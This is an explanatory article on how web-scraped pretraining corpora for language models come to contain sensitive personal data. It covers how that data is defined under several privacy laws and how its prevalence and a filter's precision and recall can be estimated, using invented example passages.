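# Sensitive personal data in web-scraped training corpora: finding it, filtering it and checking the filter for bias

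## How web text becomes training data, and what personal data it carries

A large language model is a program that learns from examples to predict which piece of text is likely to come next. Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026), in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, put the usual amount of training text at 200 billion to 20 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. Developers call this text the pretraining corpus because more specialised training follows. Most of it comes from the web.

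People use the web to describe their illnesses, argue about politics, profess or abandon a faith and come out as gay. They also write about these parts of other people's lives. Developers collect billions of pages without reading them, so such statements end up in the corpus. *Detecting Sensitive Personal Information in Japanese Pre-Training Corpora for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that crawlers may collect personal information unintentionally, and that privacy laws in various countries restrict the most sensitive kinds more tightly than the rest. To keep such statements out, developers have to find them among a great deal of text that discusses the same subjects without revealing anyone's personal information.

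### From web page to model

Collecting web text starts with a crawler, a program that follows links and saves the pages it reaches. Few developers need to run their own, because the non-profit Common Crawl publishes a free archive, which Stoltz and colleagues put at more than 300 billion pages. According to Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), that month's crawl collected 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts. Its crawler does not log in to sites, so it misses much of social media. It also obeys robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner can tell crawlers to stay away. Nearly half of a month's pages are usually in English.

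A saved web page contains code, menus and advertising, so an extraction program has to pull out the readable text. Common Crawl supplies a ready-made text version, but *MoganBert-TR* (2026), which describes a Turkish model, rejected it because it contains leftover menu text. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) measured how the choice of extractor affects model performance. Its test bed for comparing ways of selecting training text holds about 200 billion Common Crawl documents. Switching from the ready-made text to either of two dedicated extractors raised a model's score on a core set of 22 tasks by at least 2.5 points.

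Filtering then removes most of what the crawler found. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report by the non-profit Allen Institute for AI on its open model of that name, gives counts for each stage. The institute began with 252.6 billion documents. It removed those from addresses on a blocklist of spam and adult sites, then those that were too short, too long, repetitive or full of symbols, then any not in English. That left 38.8 billion documents, about 15 per cent.

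Many of those were copies, since the same page appears in multiple crawls and the same article on multiple sites. Removing exact duplicates left 12.8 billion documents, and removing near-duplicates left 9.8 billion. Cutting long repeated passages from the remaining documents reduced the total to 9.7 billion. The engineers then sorted these by topic, using 24 labels such as "Politics", scored each for quality, and chose how much of each topic and quality band to use. About 3.15 billion web documents entered the training mix, where they supply three quarters of the text.

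During training, a model predicts each next token in a text, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its predictions) to make the actual token more likely. This process covers trillions of tokens. Deleting a document from the corpus after training doesn't undo its effect on the parameters, so personal data should be removed before training starts.

### Where personal data can come out

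Personal data can be kept out of a training corpus at several stages. A site's owner can keep the crawler out with a login or a line in robots.txt. A developer can blocklist a whole site, such as one that publishes stolen records. After the text has been extracted from the web pages, a program can scan each document and either delete it or mask part of it, which means replacing a name or number with a placeholder.

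Current pipelines differ in when they mask or anonymise personally identifiable information (PII) and in what they look for. The *MoganBert-TR* team masks PII after the language check and the rule-based quality filters, but before removing duplicates. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), which describes a larger model, reports expanding a detector to cover more "global identity markers" and anonymising what it finds. As described, both steps target identifiers, and neither description mentions searching for statements about someone's health or religion.

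*Olmo 3* goes further, though only for the academic PDFs in its corpus. The engineers tried to remove documents that contain government identity numbers or login details, or that link medical, biographical, employment or similar information to a specific individual. They found that they needed to know each document's type to do this. For example, a conference paper and a bank statement may both give a person's name and employer, but only the bank statement is a problem. They therefore considered whether the writers of each type of document intend it for the public. One language model checked the first page of every PDF for personal information, a smaller one classified the document's type from the first 5,000 characters, and a set of rules combined the results. This removed 4.9 per cent of the PDFs and left 148 million.

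The main description of the web pages contains no comparable step. The PDF filter processed 156 million documents, while the web pool held about sixty times as many even after duplicates were removed. Screening the web pages before removing duplicates would have meant processing four times as many documents as screening them afterwards.

Every rule that deletes short, repetitive or badly written pages also accidentally deletes some personal disclosures. Removing duplicates helps by reducing memorisation, since a model is less likely to memorise a passage that appears once in its training data than one that appears a hundred times. Li and colleagues give this as one reason for removing them.

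### Terms and measures

Arguments about filtering go wrong when people use "personal", "sensitive" and "identifiable" as if they were the same. The examples below are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data | Information relating to an identified or identifiable living person | "Maria Keller teaches chemistry at Brandt High School." |
| PII | Names, addresses, identity numbers and similar identifiers | "Maria Keller, 14 Mill Lane, Brandt" |
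| Sensitive category | A kind of information that privacy laws protect more strictly, such as health, religion, political opinion or sexual orientation | Health, which includes having epilepsy |
| Sensitive disclosure | A passage that ties an identifiable person to a sensitive category | "Maria Keller has had epilepsy since she was nine." |
| General text on a sensitive subject | Text about health, religion, politics or sexuality that discloses nothing about an identifiable person | "Epilepsy often begins in childhood." |

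The first definition follows the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) call the regulation's wording very broad in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*. A person can be identifiable without a name. For example, if Brandt High School has only one chemistry teacher, "the chemistry teacher at Brandt High has epilepsy" is a sensitive disclosure, and a filter that masks names will miss it. PII is usually not sensitive in the legal sense, and the lists of sensitive categories vary from law to law.

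The gap between the last two rows of the table is wide in practice. Matic, Iordanou and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Sensitive URLs at Web-Scale*, trained a classifier on a web directory compiled by volunteers and ran it over about a billion English-language addresses from Common Crawl. It labelled 155 million of them sensitive, with health the largest group at around 70 million. The count covers pages *about* sensitive subjects, so it includes a page explaining chemotherapy even if the page mentions no patient. Matic and colleagues were right to measure the subject of each page because they wanted to protect visitors to such pages from online tracking. But the figure would be badly misleading as an estimate of how many pages disclose something about a person.

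Three measures describe how common disclosures are and how well a detector finds them. For example, a corpus of ten documents might contain three with a sensitive disclosure, four general texts on a sensitive subject, and three recipes. Prevalence, the share of documents that contain a disclosure, is 30 per cent. Suppose a detector flags two of the disclosures and two of the general texts. Its precision, the share of flags that are right, is two out of four, or 50 per cent. Its recall, the share of disclosures that it found, is two out of three, or 67 per cent. Accuracy, the share of all documents classified correctly, would not help here because a detector that never flagged anything would score 70 per cent, the same as this one.

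### How sensitive data reaches public pages

Much of the sensitive personal data in web text comes from the people it describes. Patients compare symptoms on health forums, converts blog about their conversion, and commenters argue about elections under their own names. CVs are a less obvious source. Hong and colleagues audited a random sample of 12.8 million items from CommonPool, a collection of captioned web images gathered through Common Crawl. CommonPool is not a text corpus, but it draws on the same web that text corpora do. Some of the CVs they found stated the applicant's religion, disability or marital status. Some also disclosed other people's details, such as the birth dates of the applicant's children.

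News is a second large source. In the same audit, news sites supplied over a third of the captions that linked a full name to a sexual orientation, and about the same share of those that linked a full name to a religion, though the counts were small (22 and 42). One caption named a high school student at a queer event. The student had given an interview and sent in the photograph, so this was a willing disclosure to the readers of one article. Political reporting similarly links names to political affiliations, on a larger scale, because it can hardly mention a candidate without naming the party.

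A directory can reveal sensitive information about people just by listing them. A diocese's page of clergy reveals the religion of everyone on it, even if the page never mentions belief. Some American states make their voter rolls public, in some cases with each voter's registered party, and private websites repost them.

Other disclosures come from third parties. Hong and colleagues distinguish the data subject, the person the data is about, from the uploader, who puts it online and may never have asked the subject. They found a photograph of a child unconscious in a hospital bed, with the child's full name and condition in the caption. The parents may well have agreed to that, but the child did not write it. A fundraising page for a friend's surgery discloses the friend's health, and an obituary that mentions a dead man's surviving husband discloses the sexual orientation of someone living.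 People also disclose such details about others in gossip threads, with worse motives.

The rest comes from leaks. One person found their medical records in LAION-5B, an earlier image collection of the same type as CommonPool. When they asked for the records to be removed, one of LAION-5B's developers replied that the website hosting the images was responsible, because the collection only stored links. It is hard to say how much leaked material concerns the four categories of sensitive data. For *The Silent Spill*, Ramadan, Mannan and colleagues (2026) searched 6.1 million addresses from security scanners, web archives and paste sites and found 12,331 potential exposures. Most involved login credentials (43 per cent) or payment data (20 per cent). Of the four categories, health data is probably the most exposed to leaks, because clinics and insurers keep records of it.

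However personal data gets online, it tends to be copied to other sites. Hong and colleagues traced an image of a document showing a social security number to a social media account in the holder's name, then found the same image on a second site. Deleting the original post would still have left that copy for a crawler to collect.

### What the DataComp-LM datasheet concedes

In their datasheet, a standard questionnaire for documenting datasets, Li and colleagues answered yes to a question about whether the data might be sensitive. The question's examples include religious beliefs, political opinions, sexual orientations and health. Li and colleagues considered it "highly likely" that the pool contains this information because people often debate such topics online. They added that people often publish it willingly and intend it to be visible, and they encouraged more research on filtering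 it.

The claim about willingness deserves some caution, since the datasheet gives no measurement for it. Other answers in the datasheet also cast doubt on it. Some private data may have become public by mistake or through malice, and people's medical information or private letters may be online without their consent, or because they believed the site was private. Nobody notified the people concerned. The remedies are modest: excluding some malicious sites, accepting removal requests by email, and filtering private material out "as low quality". But a quality filter scores how well a text is written, so it may keep a well-written letter about a sister's cancer.

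Li and colleagues gave two reasons for wanting better filters: to preserve privacy, and to discard text that might make models biased or toxic. Often both are reasons to remove the same text, such as a post that outs a named man with a slur. But a toxicity filter will miss a courteous sentence about a neighbour's HIV status, and an attack on a whole religion contains no personal data for a privacy filter to remove. A harder problem is that removing private disclosures could make models more biased. Gay people writing about their own lives disclose their orientation, while people who write about homosexuality in general, some of them with hostility, disclose nobody's. If a filter deletes the disclosures, hostile writing may make up a larger share of what the model learns on the subject. Researchers have documented this kind of uneven removal mostly in filters for toxicity, sexual content or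 quality, so for privacy filters it remains an inference.

A model can memorise sensitive text left in its training data and reproduce it, including a person's name and diagnosis. It can also expose someone through attribute inference, which means predicting a sensitive trait from clues such as the person's vocabulary or the places they mention, whether or not the trait was in the training data.

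## Deciding which text counts as sensitive personal data

Annotators, whether people or language models, need a written rule for recognising sensitive disclosures before anyone can count or remove them. The rule has to be clear enough that they all label the same passage the same way. It must specify which categories count as sensitive, when a person is identifiable, how to tell whether the information is about that person, and how to treat text that only hints at it.

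### Which categories the laws list

Lawmakers single out some kinds of information as sensitive because they expect worse consequences when it spreads. In *The Difficulty of Defining Sensitive Data*, the legal scholars Paul Quinn and Gianclaudio Malgieri describe the feared harm as chiefly discrimination against vulnerable groups. Japan's legal definition explicitly covers information whose handling could cause "unjust discrimination, prejudice or other disadvantages". Even so, the kinds of information listed as sensitive differ a good deal from one law to another.

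| Kind of information | EU (GDPR, Article 9) | Japan | California | Oregon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racial or ethnic origin | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Religion | Yes | Yes, as "creed" | Yes | Yes |
| Political opinion | Yes | Partly, as "creed" | No | No |
| Trade union membership | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Health | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sexual orientation | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Transgender or non-binary status | Not named | No | Not named | Yes |
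| Criminal record | No (Article 10 has separate rules) | Yes | No | No |
| Being a victim of crime | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Social status by birth | No | Yes | No | No |
| Citizenship or immigration status | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Identity numbers and account logins | No | No | Yes | No |
| Precise location | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Only the GDPR's list fully covers politics, religion, sexual orientation and health. It also includes genetic data, and biometric data used to identify a person.

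Japan's term for sensitive personal data is "special care-required personal information", which covers eleven items. Four concern health: medical history, disability, diagnostic results and medical treatment. Four concern crime: criminal record, criminal proceedings, being a victim, and juvenile protection proceedings. The other three are race, creed and social status. *Detecting Sensitive Personal Information in Japanese Pre-Training Corpora for Large Language Models* summarises the official guidance on each. Race includes descent and ethnic origin but not nationality or skin colour. Creed means a person's fundamental beliefs, whether ideological or religious. Social status means a position that a person cannot easily change, which excludes jobs and degrees. Examples are birth outside marriage and membership of the Buraku, a community that has long faced discrimination in Japan.

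None of the eleven items on the legal list covers sexual orientation. While correcting their labels by hand, the researchers kept finding passages about people's sexual orientation or gender identity that the list did not cover, so they added a label for them. Developers elsewhere could do the same, since they are free to protect more than the law requires.

California's definition, in section 1798.140 of its Civil Code, includes data that most people would call PII, such as passport numbers, account logins and the contents of private messages. Oregon's Consumer Privacy Act includes all personal data about a child under 13. Neither state includes political opinion, so a blog post about how a named neighbour votes falls outside both definitions. Separately, both states exempt much information that is already public, which matters a great deal for web text.

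A developer who must comply with several laws can have annotators record every category that any of those laws lists. Engineers can then select the categories a particular law covers without anyone rereading the text.

### The two-part test

A passage is a sensitive disclosure if a reader can identify a living person from it and the passage contains category information about that person. Both conditions are harder to apply than they seem.

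The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, adopted its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) for public consultation in July. Under these guidelines, names, pictures and contact details identify someone directly. Other details do so indirectly if someone could link them to an individual by "all the means reasonably likely to be used". An annotator often cannot judge that from the passage alone. For example, "the chemistry teacher at Brandt High" identifies someone only if the school has just one, which the text may not mention.

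A full name may not be enough to identify someone, and it may not be needed. "John Smith has diabetes" identifies nobody unless the rest of the page narrows down which John Smith is meant, while a singer may be recognisable from one word. The person must also be alive, which can be hard to tell from the text. A 2004 page about an 80-year-old man, for example, will rarely have been updated to mention his later death.

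The Japanese researchers dealt with most of this by requiring a full name. Their instructions to the language models that labelled the text excluded initials or given names alone, as well as the names of dead people and fictional characters. For the smaller models, they specified that a stage name or pen name counts if it identifies a specific individual. Requiring a full name makes labelling far more consistent, but it misses people whom a reader could identify by other means. The researchers acknowledge that their method does not fully cover people identifiable from an address or an email. Japanese law defines personal information more broadly, including any identifier that can single out a specific individual.

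The other condition is that the information must be about the person named. It fails most often when a passage names a professional. "Dr Lena Voss treats epilepsy" contains a full name and a disease but reveals nothing about Dr Voss's health. The researchers therefore told their largest model to check whether the named person was the subject of the information or "merely a related party", such as a doctor, a professor or someone who supports a disabled person.

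This check is difficult when the identifying details are far from the category information. The researchers found that they often are, and that deciding whether the two belong together takes a deep understanding of the text. For example, a news feature may name a woman in its headline, introduce her brother in the third paragraph and mention "his" schizophrenia in the ninth. A program that looks for names and medical words in the same document cannot tell which person the diagnosis belongs to.

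Some categories also have unclear boundaries. Two people who checked a sample of the machine's labels agreed on 93 per cent of them overall, but on only 69 per cent of those for victims of crime. They had to decide whether that category includes people injured in a war, or people who describe abuse that no authority recorded. A list of category names doesn't settle such cases, so a good labelling rule includes a decision and an example for each.

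### Text that reveals something without stating it

Many passages reveal a sensitive fact without stating it. If a profile of a man mentions his husband, readers can infer something about his sexual orientation.

In case C-184/20, *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered whether publishing data that could indirectly disclose someone's political opinions, union membership or sexual orientation counts as processing sensitive data. The director of a publicly funded body in Lithuania had not filed a declaration of his private interests. He objected that a state ethics commission would publish much of it online, including details of his spouse or partner. A court in Vilnius referred the question to the CJEU.

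The argument was about two words in Article 9, which restricts data "revealing" political opinions or religious beliefs, for example, but data "concerning" health, sex life or sexual orientation. "Revealing" easily covers indirect disclosure. "Concerning" could imply a closer link, in which case a partner's name would not qualify. Bird & Bird's *What is in a name?* notes that the Court could have taken this narrower view, on the grounds that Max, Alex and Pat are just names and do not concern anyone's orientation. But these names suggest a gender, some more clearly than others, and next to a spouse's name they suggest an orientation.

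The Court rejected the narrower view. It observed that the GDPR defines data "concerning" health as data that "reveal" a person's health status, so the two words cannot set different levels of protection. It added that leaving out indirect disclosures would undermine the purpose of the stricter rules. Data therefore counts if it can reveal a person's orientation "by means of an intellectual operation involving comparison or deduction". The formal answer mentions only sexual orientation and publication on a public authority's website, but the reasoning applies to every category in Article 9.

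Read literally, the ruling applies to far more than the case that prompted it. Heterosexuality is a sexual orientation, so "he lives in Leeds with his wife, Anna" would also be a sensitive disclosure if the text named him. A filter built on that reading would flag a large share of the biographies, obituaries and wedding notices on the web.

Later rulings have not narrowed the definition of sensitive data. In October 2024 the CJEU held, in case C-21/23, that customers' orders for non-prescription medicines from an online pharmacy were health data. A probable inference about the customer's health was enough, even though the customer might be buying for someone else. In December 2025 the Court ruled on an advertisement on a Romanian online marketplace that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services. According to EU Law Analysis (2025), the Court treated the implied claim about her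 sex life as sensitive data whether or not it was true. On that reading, annotators do not have to check whether such a claim is accurate. Lewis Silkin (2025), a law firm, also reads the ruling as covering data that reveals a protected characteristic indirectly. The Court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025), adds that operators of online marketplaces must look for advertisements containing sensitive data before publishing them.

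Japan takes the opposite approach. Its guidance excludes information that "merely suggests" one of the eleven items, such as the fact that someone buys or borrows books on religion. Annotators can apply this rule much more consistently because they only have to look for a statement. But it leaves out hints that every reader would understand. For example, a post saying that a named man collects his HIV drugs on Fridays doesn't state a diagnosis. It might still count in Japan, but only because medical treatment is a separate item.

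A developer can keep both options open by having annotators record whether the text states the information or only implies it. The broader option still needs a limit, and a reasonable one is to count an inference only if an ordinary reader would make it from the passage alone. This is narrower than the CJEU's test, which includes inferences made by cross-referencing other sources, but annotators can't check every page against the rest of the web.

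### A labelling rule and six test passages

These decisions fit into four questions, which an annotator asks in order:

1. Does the text contain information in a listed category about any particular person? If not, it is general text on a sensitive subject, or unrelated.
2. Could a reader identify that person, by name or by a combination of details, and is the person real and, as far as the text shows, alive?
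3. Is the information about that person, and not about someone they treat, teach, represent or write about?
4. Does the text state the information, or would an ordinary reader infer it?

The questions follow the order of the Japanese researchers' instructions to their largest model, which also began with the category and then checked the name and the relationship. The rule differs from those instructions in accepting more than just full names (question 2) and in keeping inferences (question 4). It applies whether or not the person published the information willingly, because the text discloses the same thing either way. Willing publication does, however, affect what a developer may do with the text.

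The table applies the rule to six invented passages, using the GDPR's categories.

| No. | Passage | Identifiable living person? | Category information about that person? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | News story: "Dana Whitlock, 17, of Harrow Bay High, took tickets at the door of the county's Queer Youth Ball." | Yes, by name | Sexual orientation | Disclosure, inferred |
| 2 | Biography: "Rabbi Miriam Adler has led the Tarrow synagogue since 2009 and writes on medieval liturgy." | Yes, by name | Religion | Disclosure, stated |
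| 3 | Cancer forum, posted by "quietheron": "Second round of chemo for my bowel cancer. I'm the only dentist in Tarrow, so the practice is shut until March." | Yes, by town and job | Health | Disclosure, stated |
| 4 | Encyclopaedia: "People with type 1 diabetes need insulin, which Frederick Banting and Charles Best extracted in 1921." | No, both men are dead | No | General text |
| 5 | Petition: "We call on Tarrow council to keep the asylum hostel open. Signed: Joan Pell, Imran Sadiq, Lucy Tran" and 400 others | Yes, by name | Political opinion | Disclosure, stated |
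| 6 | News story: "Owen Marsh, the Liberal Party member for Tarrow North, voted against the budget." | Yes, by name | Political opinion | Disclosure, stated |

Passage 1 is the least certain case. Friends and allies also attend queer events and work at them. Yet many readers would infer Dana's sexual orientation, and under the CJEU's rulings a probable inference can count as sensitive data even if it is wrong. The passage doesn't count in Japan for two separate reasons. The country's list of sensitive data doesn't include sexual orientation, and the passage only hints at it.

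In passage 2, the word "rabbi" reveals Miriam Adler's religion. The biography never describes her beliefs, but readers don't need to infer a rabbi's religion, so "stated" is the fairer label. An annotator following Japan's rule would probably agree, although one could argue that a job only suggests a person's religion.

The full-name rule would miss passage 3, but anyone in Tarrow who reads the post will know who wrote it. People farther away can find out by searching for dentists in the town.

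A crude detector would probably flag passage 4 because it has two full names and a disease in one sentence. The passage meets neither condition, since Banting and Best are dead and the encyclopaedia mentions them as researchers, not patients. If the same entry also had a sentence about a living patient, the whole document would count as sensitive, so annotators need to read to the end.

In passage 5 the opinion is at the top of the page and the four-hundredth name is far below it, so if a program splits the page before labelling it, most pieces will contain only names. The laws also differ, since neither California nor Oregon lists political opinion as sensitive, and in Japan one signature on a local issue may be too slight to show someone's fundamental beliefs. Passage 6 raises the same problem of legal coverage, though party membership is better evidence of ideology than a signature.

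Naming Owen Marsh's political party still discloses sensitive data under the GDPR's list, even though voters need that information. The label therefore cannot serve as an instruction to delete, because a developer who followed it would train a model on political news with the politicians' parties removed.

### Whether categories are the right thing to look for

In *Data Is What Data Does*, the American legal scholar Daniel Solove (2024) agrees that some situations call for more protection than others, but calls the sensitive-data approach "a dead end". He argues that the lists of categories are arbitrary, that no coherent theory explains what belongs on them, and that many categories have borders too blurry to be useful. The comparison of the four laws gives him some support, since it is hard to find a principle that makes union membership sensitive in California but not in Oregon.

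His main argument is that people can infer sensitive data from ordinary data, and that machine learning makes this easy. If the law also protects data that permits a sensitive inference, as the CJEU has held that the GDPR does, then nearly all personal data may be sensitive, and most organisations would already be breaking the law on a vast scale. In Passage 5, for example, the signatories' surnames may suggest their ethnic origins as well as the text indicating their politics. The names on a list of raffle winners would suggest ethnic origins too.

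Solove concludes that lawmakers should protect data in proportion to the harm and risk that come from collecting, using or transferring it, rather than according to its type. The same fact can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. This fits the passages rather well. The stated disclosure about Owen Marsh harms nobody, while the uncertain one about Dana Whitlock could leave a teenager without a home. The new address of a woman who has left a violent husband may be more dangerous than either, yet it is not on the GDPR's list.

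CIPL (2025), an industry-backed think tank, makes a related argument against relying on categories. It says search engines have difficulty protecting sensitive data by predefined category alone because they organize material from other people's websites without actively distinguishing the personal data in it. Developers of language models could make the same argument. It may be right, but it needs careful examination because companies that collect web text would benefit from looser rules.

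One reply is that the categories were always a way of tracking harm. Lawmakers chose health, religion and the rest because people had suffered discrimination over them. On this view the lists are rough approximations, and they differ partly because countries have different histories. Japan, for example, protects Buraku origin because the Buraku suffered discrimination there. If so, the lists have a rationale, but they still fit badly, since an approximation that treats Owen Marsh and Dana Whitlock alike is a poor guide to harm.

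The CJEU reasons that the law must cover inferences because, if it protected only explicit statements, anyone could evade it by publishing a partner's name and leaving readers to infer sexual orientation. Solove can accept this and still object that the Court's approach has no obvious limit. Japan's rule has a limit but permits the evasion. Quinn and Malgieri seek a compromise in which the purpose of the processing plays a larger part in deciding whether data is sensitive, with a "backstop" for sensitive uses that are reasonably foreseeable. A developer who scrapes billions of pages for pretraining usually has no wish to learn anyone's religion, so whether the data counts as sensitive would depend almost entirely on the backstop.

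The most practical objection to Solove is that annotators can usually identify the category of data from the text, but not the harm it could cause. That harm depends on who later asks the model about Dana Whitlock, what it answers, and who her parents are. A company deciding whether to use health records for insurance pricing can assess the risk of that one use, but a general-purpose language model has millions of uses, most of them unknown when the developer assembles the corpus.

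The EDPB's draft combines the two approaches. It keeps the prohibition on processing the listed categories, but it also suggests, as a safeguard, leaving out publications that could put particular people at risk of abuse, prejudice or physical harm, whatever the category. A labelling rule can do something similar with little extra work. Beside each label, the annotator notes whether the person is a child, whether they hold a public office to which the information is relevant, and whether they appear to have written the passage themselves. The passages about Dana Whitlock and Owen Marsh would both still count as disclosures, but the developer could use the notes to justify treating them differently.

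## Estimating how much sensitive personal data a corpus holds

A labelling rule lets annotators tell whether a document contains a sensitive disclosure. Before building a filter, a developer also needs to estimate roughly how many such documents the corpus contains. The number affects the legal risk and largely determines how many wrong flags a detector raises for each right one. Nobody can read billions of documents, so the estimate has to come from a sample.

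### From a sample to an estimate

The simplest method is to draw documents at random, label them by hand and calculate the share that contain sensitive personal data. In *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025) used this method to estimate the share of watermarked images in CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion captioned web images. They labelled 955 random images and found watermarks on 106, or 11.1 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 9 to 13 per cent. If they repeated the sampling many times, about 95 in 100 intervals calculated this way would contain the true share.

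This works for watermarks because they are common, but sensitive disclosures are much rarer. When Hong and colleagues searched part of CommonPool for captions linking a full name to an LGBTQ identity, they confirmed about one such caption per 580,000 items. An annotator who labelled 955 random items would almost certainly find none.

Researchers therefore start with a much larger random sample, often millions of documents, and narrow it before anyone reads it. A program picks out the documents that contain people's names, and a keyword search keeps those that also contain a word such as "lesbian" or "Hindu". People read what remains and count only the real disclosures. To estimate the total for the whole corpus, the researchers multiply that count by the ratio of corpus size to sample size and report an uncertainty interval.

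The result is usually a lower bound. Narrowing discards most documents unread, and some of those contain disclosures that the name program or the keywords missed. Overcounting is less of a problem because a person has checked every document in the count.

### The CommonPool audit

Hong and colleagues used the smallest released version of CommonPool, a random sample of 12.8 million items, or 0.1 per cent of the whole. They searched the captions and the text visible in the images. They used Presidio to find names; it is a free Microsoft tool that combines search patterns with a name-recognition model. They kept only two-word names and discarded those of cartoon characters and historical figures. Then they searched for words describing religions, racial and ethnic groups, and sexual orientations, and read the matches.

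| Linked to a full name | Confirmed in 12.8 million items | Of these, from news sites | Scaled to 12.8 billion | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LGBTQ identity | 22 | 8 | 22,000 | 14,000 to 33,000 |
| Religion | 42 | 15 | 42,000 | 30,000 to 57,000 |
| Race or ethnicity | 81 | 14 | 81,000 | 64,000 to 101,000 |

The confirmed counts come from the paper, and the last two columns are calculated from them. Each item in CommonPool had a one in 1,000 chance of being in the sample, so 22 confirmed items correspond to an estimated 22,000 in the whole collection.

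The intervals are based on the Poisson distribution, which describes how a count of rare, independent events varies by chance. If the expected count is λ, the probability of seeing exactly *k* events is λ^k · e^(−λ) / *k*!, and the standard deviation is the square root of λ. For a count of 22, the standard deviation is about 4.7, so two standard deviations either way gives a rough range of 13 to 31.

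The exact method finds the range of λ that fits the observation. The lower limit is 13.8, where a sample would contain 22 or more hits only 2.5 per cent of the time, and the upper limit is 33.3, where a sample would contain 22 or fewer only 2.5 per cent of the time. Multiplying both limits by 1,000 gives roughly 14,000 to 33,000.

That range accounts only for sampling error. It would be just as narrow if the search had missed nine disclosures out of ten, and the search certainly missed some. The search focused on English, and its two-word rule leaves out singers known by one name and many Spanish speakers, who often use two surnames. It could also miss a caption that mentions a man's husband but contains none of the keywords.

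Duplicates break the assumption that hits are independent. If fifty websites carry the same caption, a sample may contain it several times or not at all, so the Poisson interval is too narrow. The counts are also a poor measure of harm, because many of the captions describe celebrities whose race is common knowledge or religious leaders whose title reveals their faith.

Scaling up from 0.1 per cent seems reasonable, at least for common features. Lee and colleagues looked for copyright notices in the English part of the same subset and in one ten times larger, and found shares of 2.56 and 2.55 per cent respectively.

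To find CVs, Hong and colleagues searched the text in the images for terms such as "curriculum vitae". This returned 3,770 items, 3,634 of which could still be downloaded. They removed illegible documents and obvious fakes, which left 805. They then looked for the applicants online and kept the 168 whose CVs matched a public profile or news report on at least three details, such as job title, city and graduation year. Some of these CVs gave the applicant's race or criminal record, in addition to the religions and disabilities mentioned earlier.

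From the 168, they estimated that CommonPool contains between 136,000 and 200,000 such CVs. A plain Poisson interval would run from about 144,000 to 195,000. Theirs is wider because they applied a Bonferroni correction, which widens every interval in a study to make it likely that all of them contain their true values. The estimate covers only CVs whose applicants the researchers could find online. The 805 CVs from the earlier stage would scale to about 800,000, though some of those may describe invented people. Many CVs state nothing in a sensitive category, so neither figure counts sensitive disclosures.

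The audit has no comparable figure for health. Presidio labelled about 8,900 captions as "medical", but multiplying that count by 1,000, to nearly nine million, would not give a usable estimate. On inspection, many of Presidio's flags of all kinds proved false, and it often labelled random strings of digits or letters as identity numbers. The audit gives no separate error rate for the medical label, and even a correct medical flag does not show that the text links an illness to a named person. Hong and colleagues did not search for political opinions.

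The rates for captions also don't carry over to web pages, which are much longer and so have more room for both a name and a diagnosis. *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023), a comparison of ten corpora, found that the captions in one English image collection average about 13 tokens. Documents in C4, a text corpus that Google researchers built from a 2019 Common Crawl snapshot, average about 420.

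### When a sample contains no disclosures

A corpus may still contain disclosures even if a developer labels a few thousand random documents and finds none. The sample only puts an upper limit on their prevalence. If the true prevalence is *p*, the chance of drawing *n* documents without a disclosure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, so a developer who finds no disclosures in *n* random documents can be 95 per cent confident that prevalence is below 3/*n*.

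If a random sample of 3,000 documents contains no sensitive disclosures, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the rate of such documents is 0.1 per cent. The *Olmo 3* training mix has 3.15 billion web documents, so about three million of them could still contain disclosures. Lowering the limit to one in a million would require a sample of three million documents with no disclosures.

Subramani, Luccioni and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Personal Information in Training Corpora*, searched C4 for several kinds of identifier, using Presidio and their own regular expressions, which are patterns that match strings of a certain shape. Presidio flagged 2.35 million US Social Security numbers. The team checked 200 of these flags at random, and all were wrong. Applied to flags instead of documents, the rule gives an upper limit of 1.5 per cent on the share that were real, or about 35,000 numbers.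 The corpus certainly contained some real numbers, because the team had already found a page listing the Social Security numbers of dead people.

A developer can look for disclosures lost through narrowing by labelling a random sample of the discarded documents, but the same rule limits what this check can show. If the CommonPool auditors had labelled 3,000 randomly chosen discarded items and found no disclosures, up to 0.1 per cent of the discarded items could still have contained one, or about 12,800 items in the sample they audited. They confirmed disclosures in 142 items, so the check could not have shown whether they had found most of the disclosures or only about one in ninety.

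Annotators can use the same time better by concentrating on the discarded documents that look most suspicious, such as those with a name and a word loosely related to health, and sampling the rest more thinly. The developer then has to weight each group by its size when adding up the results, so that the heavily sampled groups do not count for too much.

### Correcting a count of unchecked flags

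For a large corpus, developers often have only a detector's raw number of flags. Two corrections turn it into an estimate. Multiplying by precision removes the wrong flags, and dividing by recall adds back the disclosures that the detector missed:

true number ≈ flags × precision ÷ recall

For the invented ten-document corpus used earlier, the formula gives 4 × 0.5 ÷ 0.67, which is three, the right number of disclosures.

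It is difficult to get values for precision and recall that apply to the corpus in question. Lee and colleagues tested a watermark detector on a standard benchmark, where half of the images had watermarks, and measured 97 per cent precision and 96 per cent recall. On their 955 random web images, the figures fell to 43 and 52 per cent. These rates imply that the detector flagged about 129 of the 955 images, 55 of them correctly. Correcting the 129 flags with the web figures gives an estimate of 106 watermarked images, which is necessarily correct because those figures were measured on the same images. Using the benchmark figures instead gives about 130, which is nearly a quarter too high.

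Part of that fall in precision came from watermarks being rarer on the web than in the benchmark. The detector wrongly flagged about 2.5 per cent of clean benchmark images. On the web, clean images outnumber watermarked ones eight to one, so even with the benchmark's error rates, precision would drop to about 83 per cent. The rest of the fall came from the detectors' tendency to mistake any text in a picture for a watermark. If only one image in a thousand had a watermark, precision would be below 4 per cent at the benchmark's error rates. Sensitive disclosures are probably at least that rare in many corpora, so most flags from a fairly good detector are likely to be wrong.

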